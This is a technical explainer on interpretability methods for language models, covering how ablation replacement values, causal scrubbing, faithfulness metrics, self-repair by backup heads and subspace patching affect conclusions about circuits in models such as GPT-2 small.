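An invented example shows how much the replacement value matters. Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of the prompts and 11 on the other half, and the logit difference is the component's output minus 6. The logit difference is then 3 or 5, so the model is always right.

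| Replacement | Logit difference, normally 3 | Logit difference, normally 5 | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | −6 | 101 |
| Mean (10) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Random prompt | 3 or 5 | 3 or 5 | 2 |
| Paired counterfactual from the other half | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Most of the component's output is a constant 10 that the rest of the model relies on. Zeroing the component removes this constant and makes every answer wrong. Replacing the output with its mean keeps the constant and removes only the part that varies between prompts.

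García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) permanently removed components of GPT-2 small that a task didn't seem to need (*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). Zero ablation is equivalent to deleting a component, while mean ablation replaces it with a fixed vector. On a task that completes acronyms such as "CEO", zero ablation could shrink the model by up to 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, a model 33% smaller, with only two attention heads and all its MLP layers, still got every test example right.

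The mean-ablated models also lacked many heads that researchers had identified by hand. For IOI, a model that kept all its MLP layers but only 57% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit reached 100% accuracy. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that an average output can stand in for some heads that looked important under other replacements. Accuracy is also a lenient measure, since the correct name can lose much of its lead and still rank first.

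### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish two sources of damage from replacing a component's value. "Deletion" is the loss of the information about the prompt that the component supplied. "Spoofing" is the effect of wrong information in the new value. That information can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it can conflict with what other components supply and produce a state that never occurred in training.

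Two interventions can remove the same information but produce very different losses. For example, a classifier might have two possible inputs and depend entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, the sensible output is 50% for each label, with a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

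Replacing a component's output with its mean can also disrupt later layers. Suppose a component outputs −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest, and a later layer squares this number and multiplies it by 4. The result is always 4, so the sign has no effect. The mean is 0, which the component never outputs, and using it lowers the result to 0. Replacing the output with 1 on every prompt would keep the result at 4.

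Optimal ablation looks for such a harmless constant:

*a*\* = the *a* that minimizes the average of *L*(model with A set to *a*, full model),

where *L* is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. No other total ablation can have a lower expected loss. A random replacement that is independent of the prompt amounts to picking a constant by lot, and its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. Since the optimal constant also withholds all information about the prompt, any additional loss under another total ablation must come from spoofing.

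They measured this for all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this one's (median) | Rank correlation with paired counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

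For the median component, the replacement value caused about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and nearly nine tenths from zeroing. Optimal ablation's high correlation with the paired counterfactual supports it only if the paired counterfactual is itself a good standard. Li and Janson think paired counterfactuals were the best earlier method where suitable pairs exist, because the shared words reduce conflicts with the rest of the network.

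### Optimal constants in circuits

The best constants depend on which other components are removed, so ACDC would have to retrain them for every circuit it tests. Li and Janson therefore developed a search that trains the constants while it learns which connections to keep. At 1,000 connections, the IOI circuits it found with optimal constants had a loss 32% lower than with paired counterfactuals, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random prompts.

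They also compared these circuits with ones earlier researchers had found by hand. With the other replacements, the search found smaller IOI circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the manual circuit, but with optimal constants the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. For the task of completing a later year, the reductions were 70% to 84% with the other replacements and 42% with optimal constants.

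Li and Janson argue that careful manual work probably found the important components, and that the other replacements made these circuits look worse than they are. But the constants are trained to suit each circuit, so they may also make up for something the handmade circuits lack.

### Factual recall and predictions from intermediate layers

Li and Janson then repeated the causal tracing experiment in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. They trained the constants on 60% of the facts and tested on the rest. The correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

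The new traces had higher peaks and lower values elsewhere. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest peak under noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. Restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8%, so the experiment depended less on restoring whole blocks of layers.

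Part of the rise in the peaks follows from the method, because Li and Janson chose the constant that lets the restored component recover as much as possible. That choice can't explain the lower scores in layers 15 to 23, so the sharper contrast is better evidence than the peaks alone. Li and Janson leave open whether better traces would help with editing facts.

A third application is estimating what a model could already predict partway through its layers. Geva and colleagues multiplied intermediate states by the unembedding matrix, which is equivalent to zeroing the output of every later layer at that position. A "tuned lens" avoids this zeroing by training a linear map from the intermediate state to the final one. Li and Janson instead replaced the later attention outputs at the last position with optimal constants, so that no more information could reach that position from other words,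 and let the MLP layers run as usual.

In GPT-2 XL, the loss of these predictions dropped below 0.01 around layer 35 of 48, a level that the tuned lens did not reach at any layer. By that depth, the final position evidently holds nearly all the information from the other words that the model uses to make its prediction.

Intermediate layers are known to sometimes classify text more accurately than the model's final output, and the new method usually found a larger gain than the tuned lens did. This was true on 12 of 15 datasets when the prompt contained correctly labelled examples and on 11 of 15 when the labels were wrong. On a test of Wikipedia topics with correct labels, the best layer beat the output by 18.0 percentage points with the new method and by 2.9 with the tuned lens. With wrong labels, the gains were 28.8 and 19.2 points respectively.

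### When the constant favours an answer

An optimal constant contains no information about the individual prompt, but it can contain information about the task. Suppose one component determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no", and the model answers "yes" on 80% of the prompts. Replacing the component with a constant that makes both answers equally likely gives a loss of 0.69. The optimal constant gives "yes" a probability of 80%, which lowers the loss to 0.50. The component then looks less important, although the model has lost just as much information about each prompt. New prompts from the same dataset wouldn't expose the problem, because "yes" would be just as common.

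*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the full model, and how much such a bias improves the match. For a Qwen model answering multiple-choice science questions, adding a fitted constant to each answer option's score raised agreement on errors from 38.5% to 62.8%, and on correct answers from 59.3% to 70.3%. Both results are from 169 questions not used for fitting. The adjustment changed only the output scores, so it did not make the circuit a better explanation of the model.

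The same study tested optimal ablation, which improved agreement for some circuits in a model that completes Python documentation but left large gaps for IOI. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's particular errors.

Li and Janson raise a related concern, that replacing a component with a constant may activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup heads in the IOI circuit weaken this argument, since they take over when the name mover heads are removed.

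The training loss also matters. *MIB* trains its constants to predict the correct answers, while Li and Janson train theirs to match the full model. They warn that a circuit judged by correct answers can outperform the model if it leaves out components that hurt on this task but help elsewhere, which would make it a poor description of what the model does.

### Causal scrubbing: resampling a whole hypothesis

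All of these replacements test whether a component matters, but not whether a researcher has described its function correctly. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, extends resampling to test a complete explanation. The researcher states which parts of the network compute which quantities, then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that doing so should not hurt the model's performance.

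In one of the post's examples, the input contains three numbers. The hypothesis states that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks the second, and D combines them with "or". The third number and component C supposedly don't matter. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), this permits the following swaps:

- A's activations are interchangeable, because both first numbers are greater than 3.
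- B's activations are not, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.
- D's activations are interchangeable, because "or" gives true in both cases.
- C can take its activation from any input at all.

Causal scrubbing works back from the output. For each part that the explanation treats as important, it picks a random input that matches the original on the relevant quantity, then does the same for everything that feeds into that part. Parts that the explanation treats as unimportant get activations from an unrelated input. One run can therefore combine many inputs. Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions test whether a swap changes the answer as predicted, whereas causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve the behaviour, all at once.

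The score compares losses:

recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − scrubbed loss) / (loss with shuffled labels − original loss).

A score of 100% means that the swaps did no harm on average. Redwood Research tested its explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. One claim named three attention heads and what each checks. Adding a claim about how two of those heads get their information gave a score of 88%, and adding one about the third head instead gave 84%. With all the claims included, the score was 72%, because a more detailed explanation permits more swaps and so has more ways to fail.

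For induction heads in a two-layer model, the simple explanation scored 35%. The score rose to 86% when the researchers let the heads compare three consecutive words, added further paths and treated three earlier heads separately. The simple explanation thus left out much of what the heads do, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached the same conclusion with path patching.

An explanation can score well despite being flawed. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. An explanation can score too well by leaving out components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers, since scrambling their outputs may help the behaviour. Swapping activations independently can also remove harmful correlations between errors. If two errors each have a variance of 1 and are perfectly correlated, their sum has a variance of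 4, but drawing them from separate inputs reduces it to 2.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. One of the researchers later commented on the post that they were confused about what such scores mean, since a low score could come from a wrong explanation or from many small omissions. In another comment, the team credited these results with persuading it to give up interpretability research a few months later.

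*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to understand. Even in these models, one of the two requirements of causal scrubbing was much harder to meet than a test with mean ablation, which the study used instead.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, measured how much a circuit's score depends on such choices. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies, including those of Vig, Meng, Wang and Conmy and their colleagues, and found that no two were the same. They then retested the IOI circuit, whose original score of 87% came from replacing whole heads with their mean activations at positions where they had no role in the circuit.

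| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace individual connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use values from single three-name prompts instead of means | Lower, though not significantly when replacing connections |
| Replace excluded parts at all positions and ignore the circuit's positions | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |

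Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Replacing connections at the circuit's positions matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely, yet it gave a median well above 100%. This version also removes connections the circuit doesn't include between the heads it retains. The higher score suggests some of these connections had been lowering the logit difference, so the circuit omits part of how the model behaves.

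The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is computed. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, while the circuit has 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5 / 2.25 = 67%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%. Miller and colleagues got a substantially higher score for IOI when they averaged the per-prompt percentages. Those percentages also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

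A common form of normalization, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses, brings in the replacement value a second time:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated).

Suppose the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3. Faithfulness is (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75 if the fully ablated model scores 0, and (3 + 2) / (4 + 2) ≈ 0.83 if it scores −2.

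The choice of replacement value can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a transformer compiled from a short program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection if removed connections are set to zero, because that destroys the position information, but can omit it if their values are copied from another input, which supplies the same positions.

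Conmy and colleagues searched for a known circuit by replacing values with those from other inputs, but compared the results with the circuit that is correct when values are replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for the search and the reference circuit, and ran every search over connections, three different search methods recovered the circuit perfectly. A mismatch with a known circuit may therefore reflect two definitions of the task. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend replacing values with zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and with means if it should cover only the choice between names.

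Some recent studies check their results with a second replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which tests whether circuits are consistent and specific to a task, repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* measures how the effect of a fixed set of heads varies with the replacement value, without assuming that one circuit is correct for every value.

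The choice of replacement value sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add 1 to every sum. Ablating a group of heads with zeros, with means from ordinary addition or with values specific to each prompt made the model give the ordinary sum every time. This agreement makes it unlikely that the replacement value produced the effect, although accuracies of 0% on the add-1 task and 100% on ordinary addition could hide smaller differences in the logits.

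## Backup heads and self-repair after ablation

When a component is ablated, later components may change their outputs in ways that partly offset the damage, regardless of the replacement value. This is called self-repair, and researchers first noticed it in the IOI circuit.

### What took over from the name movers

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

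The researchers then repeated path patching in the ablated model to see which heads now produced the answer. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers did less harm, and one of them, head 10.7, now helped. The researchers used the name "backup name movers" for the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit. They describe the cutoff as arbitrary.

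Only four of the eight backup heads resemble name movers before ablation. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and one attends more to the first "John". The last attends to the second "John", but the paper describes it in one place as copying that name and in another as lowering its logit.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and measured the change more closely. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

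### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned to cope with missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network at each training step. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. So self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

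They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time at the final position. The replacement values came from 15 other prompts. They measured each layer's importance for the model's leading answer in two ways:

direct effect = what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit

total effect = change in the answer's logit after ablating the layer.

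For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes that effect and may also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated layer.

To find out why, the researchers compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add much more to the answer's logit, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

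They also found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the leading answer, partly cancelling the increase from attention layers. After an ablation, that increase was smaller, so the MLP layers lowered the logit less.

A toy model shows why these two responses are easy to confuse. Let the output be *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* normally equals *u*.

| Arrangement | *f* when *x* = *u* | *f* when *x* = 0 | Output in both cases |
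|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | *u* | *u* |
| Erasure | −*u* | 0 | 0 |

Under erasure, setting *x* to 0 never changes the output, even though *x* has a direct effect of *u*, because *f* always cancels that effect. This differs from a backup, where *x* contributes to the output and another component can take over if *x* is ablated.

In Chinchilla, the later layers' response was most predictable when attention layer 23 of 32 was ablated. That layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response, which came almost entirely from MLP layers reducing the logit less than usual. When earlier layers were ablated, other attention layers contributed more. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, with the attention and MLP responses together restoring about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2.0 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6.

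### Measuring repair for a single head

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, using ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect,

where the logit is that of the correct next token.

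In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Its replacement comes from unrelated text and adds almost nothing to this logit, so the direct effect changes by −0.5. The logit itself changes by only −0.2. The self-repair is

−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The rest of the network made up for 60% of the loss. If the logit had fallen by 0.8 instead, the result would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda interpret a negative value for a helpful head as damage to later components rather than repair.

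Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Removing a head that had been helping sometimes improved the model's prediction of the correct token. For some heads with sizable direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the damage from removing the head. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming a fixed rate of repair, such as the 70% in Chinchilla.

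### Repair by rescaling

Part of the repair comes from the model's final normalization and requires no response from later heads or MLP layers. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a scaling factor proportional to the length of that vector. The output of a head that helps predict the correct token often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. In that case, removing the output shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor and amplifies everything that remains.

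For a head with no other heads or MLP layers after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect,

where *S*′ is the factor after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect changes by −0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Then

change in logit = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21.

In the earlier example, a 2% change in scale is enough to produce nearly all the repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

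The replacement value affects how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio *S*/*S*′ was above 1 for 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they used its mean output, and 100% when they used zeros. Zeroing another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though its direct effect on that logit had been positive.

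They estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The figure is rough because they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating. In places they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also traced the erasure in late MLP layers to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7. They call this anti-erasure. The small drop accurately measures the head's net contribution but understates its direct effect.

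A few neurons often account for much of the response to an ablation. When the researchers ablated one head in Llama-7B on the tokens where it mattered most, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

The neurons involved in self-repair differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Small changes in many other neurons, in both directions, largely cancelled out.

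### Copy suppression

Attention heads can erase too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, on ordinary web text. They found that its main role is to stop the model from repeating words too readily. For the prompt "All's fair in love and", it works like this:

1. Earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared.
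2. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more probable.

To test how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything else it does. They let the head only lower the logits of words it attended to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from replacing the head's whole output with its mean:

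effect explained = 1 − (KL divergence with the restricted head) / (KL divergence with the mean).

The result was 76.9%. The explanation doesn't say exactly when the head will suppress a word or by how much.

In the IOI task, the negative heads suppress the name movers' prediction of "Mary", so they have less to suppress when the name movers are ablated. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed when they ablated the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total self-repair by later heads.

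Backup name movers contribute to the repair in the opposite way.

| Type of head | Attention to "Mary" when name movers predict it | Effect of that attention on the logit of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Negative name mover | Increases | Lowers it |
| Backup name mover | Decreases | Raises it |

Ablating the name movers reverses the change in attention in both negative heads and backup heads, and both reversals raise the logit of "Mary". But the two types of head seem to respond to different signals. Negative heads respond partly to the vector that raises the logit of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed that vector from the input to the later heads, most backup heads behaved much as before, so something else in the name movers' output must suppress them. The researchers did not identify what it was.

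### Why a model would have backups

Language models do not lose components in normal operation, so it is unclear why training would enable them to compensate for a missing one. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so favor models that can work without them.

Rushing and Nanda favour another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which many layers refine. Several heads can perform the same step, and the first one to do so leaves a signal that the step is done. If a researcher removes that head, a later head performs the step instead.

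They found some support for this hypothesis in the IOI circuit. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. Some of these heads also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, so "backup" describes their role in this task rather than a permanent function. But previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have backups, and self-repair through rescaling can be explained without any purpose, so the hypothesis probably covers only part of self-repair.

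### Removing the primary heads first

Because backups do little while the primary heads are working, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. They rank candidates by

score = size of the effect with the primary heads removed − size of the effect in the intact model.

Conditional co-ablation measures the size of an effect as the average squared change in the logits, weighted by each token's probability under the intact model. It doesn't require a list of correct answers, but the researcher has to know which primary heads to remove.

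The team removed the three name movers of the IOI circuit and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| How heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
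| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The subtraction helps because it discounts heads that were already important. The choice of primary heads also matters. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far they shifted the output. Removing the 16 best-matching sets gave an average score of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

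Rescaling does not explain the result either. Holding the normalization factors at their clean values raised the score to 0.983.

The 0.941 figure is not fully independent evidence, because Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by removing the same three heads and looking for new contributors. In a more informative test that doesn't rely on those labels, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those eight could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were frozen, although the random result varied widely.

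Adding the same eight heads to a circuit without the backups also brought its response to losing the name movers closer to the full model's. The gap between the two responses shrank from 0.47 to 0.24.

The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The score agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, induction heads chosen by the method completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they did better than the next most obvious induction heads in only five of the eight.

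### The dose account

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that become active when the name movers are removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that compensating components are already active in the intact model, where they counteract the signal that the researcher later removes. When that signal weakens, they counteract it less, which looks like repair.

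Complete deletion tests only one level of damage, so it can't show whether a component switches on or responds in proportion to the damage. Ahmad and colleagues varied the damage in steps. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classify statements as true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

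Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on a statement, *a*′ its activation on the paired statement and *m* the midpoint between them. The dose λ sets the activation to

*m* + λ(*a* − *a*′) / 2.

At λ = 1, the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0, it has the same value for both statements, and at λ = −1, it takes the value for the opposite statement, as in an ordinary activation patch.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so *m* = 4. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives

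4 + 2λ = 0, so λ = −2.

Zeroing has pushed the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement would. Replacing its value with the mean usually gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose varies from pair to pair. Using a value from a random prompt gives a dose that depends on the prompt. In all three cases, the researcher hasn't chosen how strong the intervention is.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of later neurons and other small units in the weights, which they call directions. They replaced a direction's activation with its value on the paired statement, with the core held at the opposite dose, and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct verdict fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

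*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is a direction's contribution at a neutral dose, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction is a counterweight if γ is negative, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, because it passes the signal on.

For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B had a combined contribution on the two kinds of statement of −2.1 at λ = 1 and +1.1 at λ = −1. The line through these points has intercept own = −0.5 and slope γ = −1.6. In the intact model (λ = 1), the neuron therefore reduces support for the correct verdict. The line predicts that it still does so at λ = 0, but only about a quarter as much.

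Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at two doses not used to fit them, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Because these doses lay between the fitted ones, the test supports a smooth response but doesn't rule out a gentle curve. Directions whose weights were better aligned with the core's output also tended to respond more strongly, which suggests that the connection exists before any ablation.

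The evidence covers one true-or-false task, measured at a single token, and the IOI circuit. In that circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers selected the true-or-false directions because their outputs promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about the rest of the model.

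A component can have a negative slope and still support the answer in the intact model. With own = 1.0 and γ = −0.5, for example, a component contributes 0.5 at λ = 1 and 1.5 at λ = −1, so it helps throughout but helps more when the core is damaged. The eight IOI backups look more like this as a group, since their direct contribution was already positive, at 0.57, before it rose to 1.68.

The two accounts are therefore more similar than their descriptions suggest. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers, which fits a graded connection better than a switch. Conditional co-ablation identifies which components gain importance, and the dose experiments show how their contribution changes as the dose increases. It is not yet known whether the relationship is also linear for other tasks, especially those with longer answers.

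Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. Rushing and Nanda's estimate is larger, but the two are compatible because deleting a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, and swapping in the value from an opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so.

### Reading a small drop

A component may be important even if ablating it causes only a small drop. A backup may have replaced it, a later component may have stopped cancelling its output, or rescaling may have amplified the remaining signal. Similarly, ablating one input to an OR gate has no effect if another input is active. Self-repair is also one source of the interaction terms that make noising and denoising disagree.

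Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is often a manageable problem when researchers only want to know which components belong in a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair, though borderline ones may be misclassified. But repair can be almost complete on a narrow task, as the 5% drop for the name movers shows. McGrath and colleagues add that automated searches remove components one after another, so later measurements describe a network that has already compensated for earlier removals.

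Several checks can reveal a role that a single ablation hides.

| Check | What it shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the direct effect | What the component itself adds to the logits | Misses components that work through later ones, such as induction heads |
| Ablate the component together with possible backups | Whether the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects | The researcher has to know or guess the backups |
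| Freeze later components at their clean outputs | How much damage occurs when they cannot respond | Also blocks effects that normally pass through them |
| Freeze the final normalization factor | How much of the repair comes from rescaling | Leaves repair by heads and MLP layers in place |

Freezing every later component and the normalization factor leaves only the direct effect. Freezing only a few suspected backups is a more specific intervention. Rushing and Nanda also recommend path patching and advise against zero ablation because it tends to change the norm of the residual stream the most.

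In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and freezing the eight known backups lowered it by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

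## Patching neurons, features and subspaces, and the risk of unnatural activations

Most of the experiments so far replaced the output of a whole head or layer. That output can carry several pieces of information at once, and replacing it changes them all together. For example, the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit carry both the repeated name and its position. To isolate one piece of information, researchers patch smaller units, down to a single direction in activation space. Smaller units take longer to search, and patching only part of an activation can create a vector the model would never produce by itself.

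### Units from coarse to fine

The table counts the candidates at one token position in GPT-2 small.

| Unit | Candidates | What a patch can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | 12 | Whether the position holds the information at that depth | Which component supplied it |
| Output of an attention or MLP layer | 24 | Whether that layer adds the information | Contributions spread over several layers |
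| Attention head | 144 | Which head moves the information | Information that several heads supply jointly |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | Whether a single number carries it | Information spread over many neurons |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Depends on the autoencoder | Whether a direction learned in advance matters | Whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce |
| Subspace | Unlimited | Whether one direction, or a few, carry a chosen variable | Whether the model normally uses them |

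A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few directions, called features, drawn from a large collection. A feature can span many neurons, and researchers can find it without specifying a task.

Testing every neuron takes 256 times as many runs as testing every head, and testing every subspace is impossible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that even a researcher with a specific algorithm in mind may have to test many ways of matching its variables to activations.

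### Swapping one direction

Let **h** be an activation in the run that the researcher wants to change, and **v** a vector of length 1. Patching along **v** gives

**h**(patched) = **h** + **v** (**v** · (**h**(source) − **h**)).

The dot product measures how far apart the two activations are along **v**. The patch removes that difference and leaves the components orthogonal to **v** unchanged.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why this can succeed where patching a neuron fails. Their small network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons compute

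*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and it answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both.

Take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. The activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28), with sums of 0.60 and 1.88. If a patch transferred *x*₁ and nothing else, the answer should change to "true". Copying the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Patching along **v** = (0.94, 0.34) works:

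**v** · (**h**(source) − **h**) = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 1

**h**(patched) = (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28).

Using (1, 0) as the source gives the same patched vector, because **v** encodes *x*₁ but not *x*₂. Someone who patched only neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent its inputs separately.

### Distributed alignment search

In a real model nobody knows **v** in advance. Geiger and colleagues find it by training, with a method called distributed alignment search (DAS):

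1. Write down an algorithm for the task and choose one of its variables.
2. For each pair of base and source inputs, work out what the algorithm would output on the base if that variable had its source value.
3. Rotate both activations with a matrix, copy one or more coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the model finish its run.
4. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent so that the model gives the algorithm's output more often. The model's own weights stay fixed.
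5. Test the result on new pairs. The share of pairs on which the model gives the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

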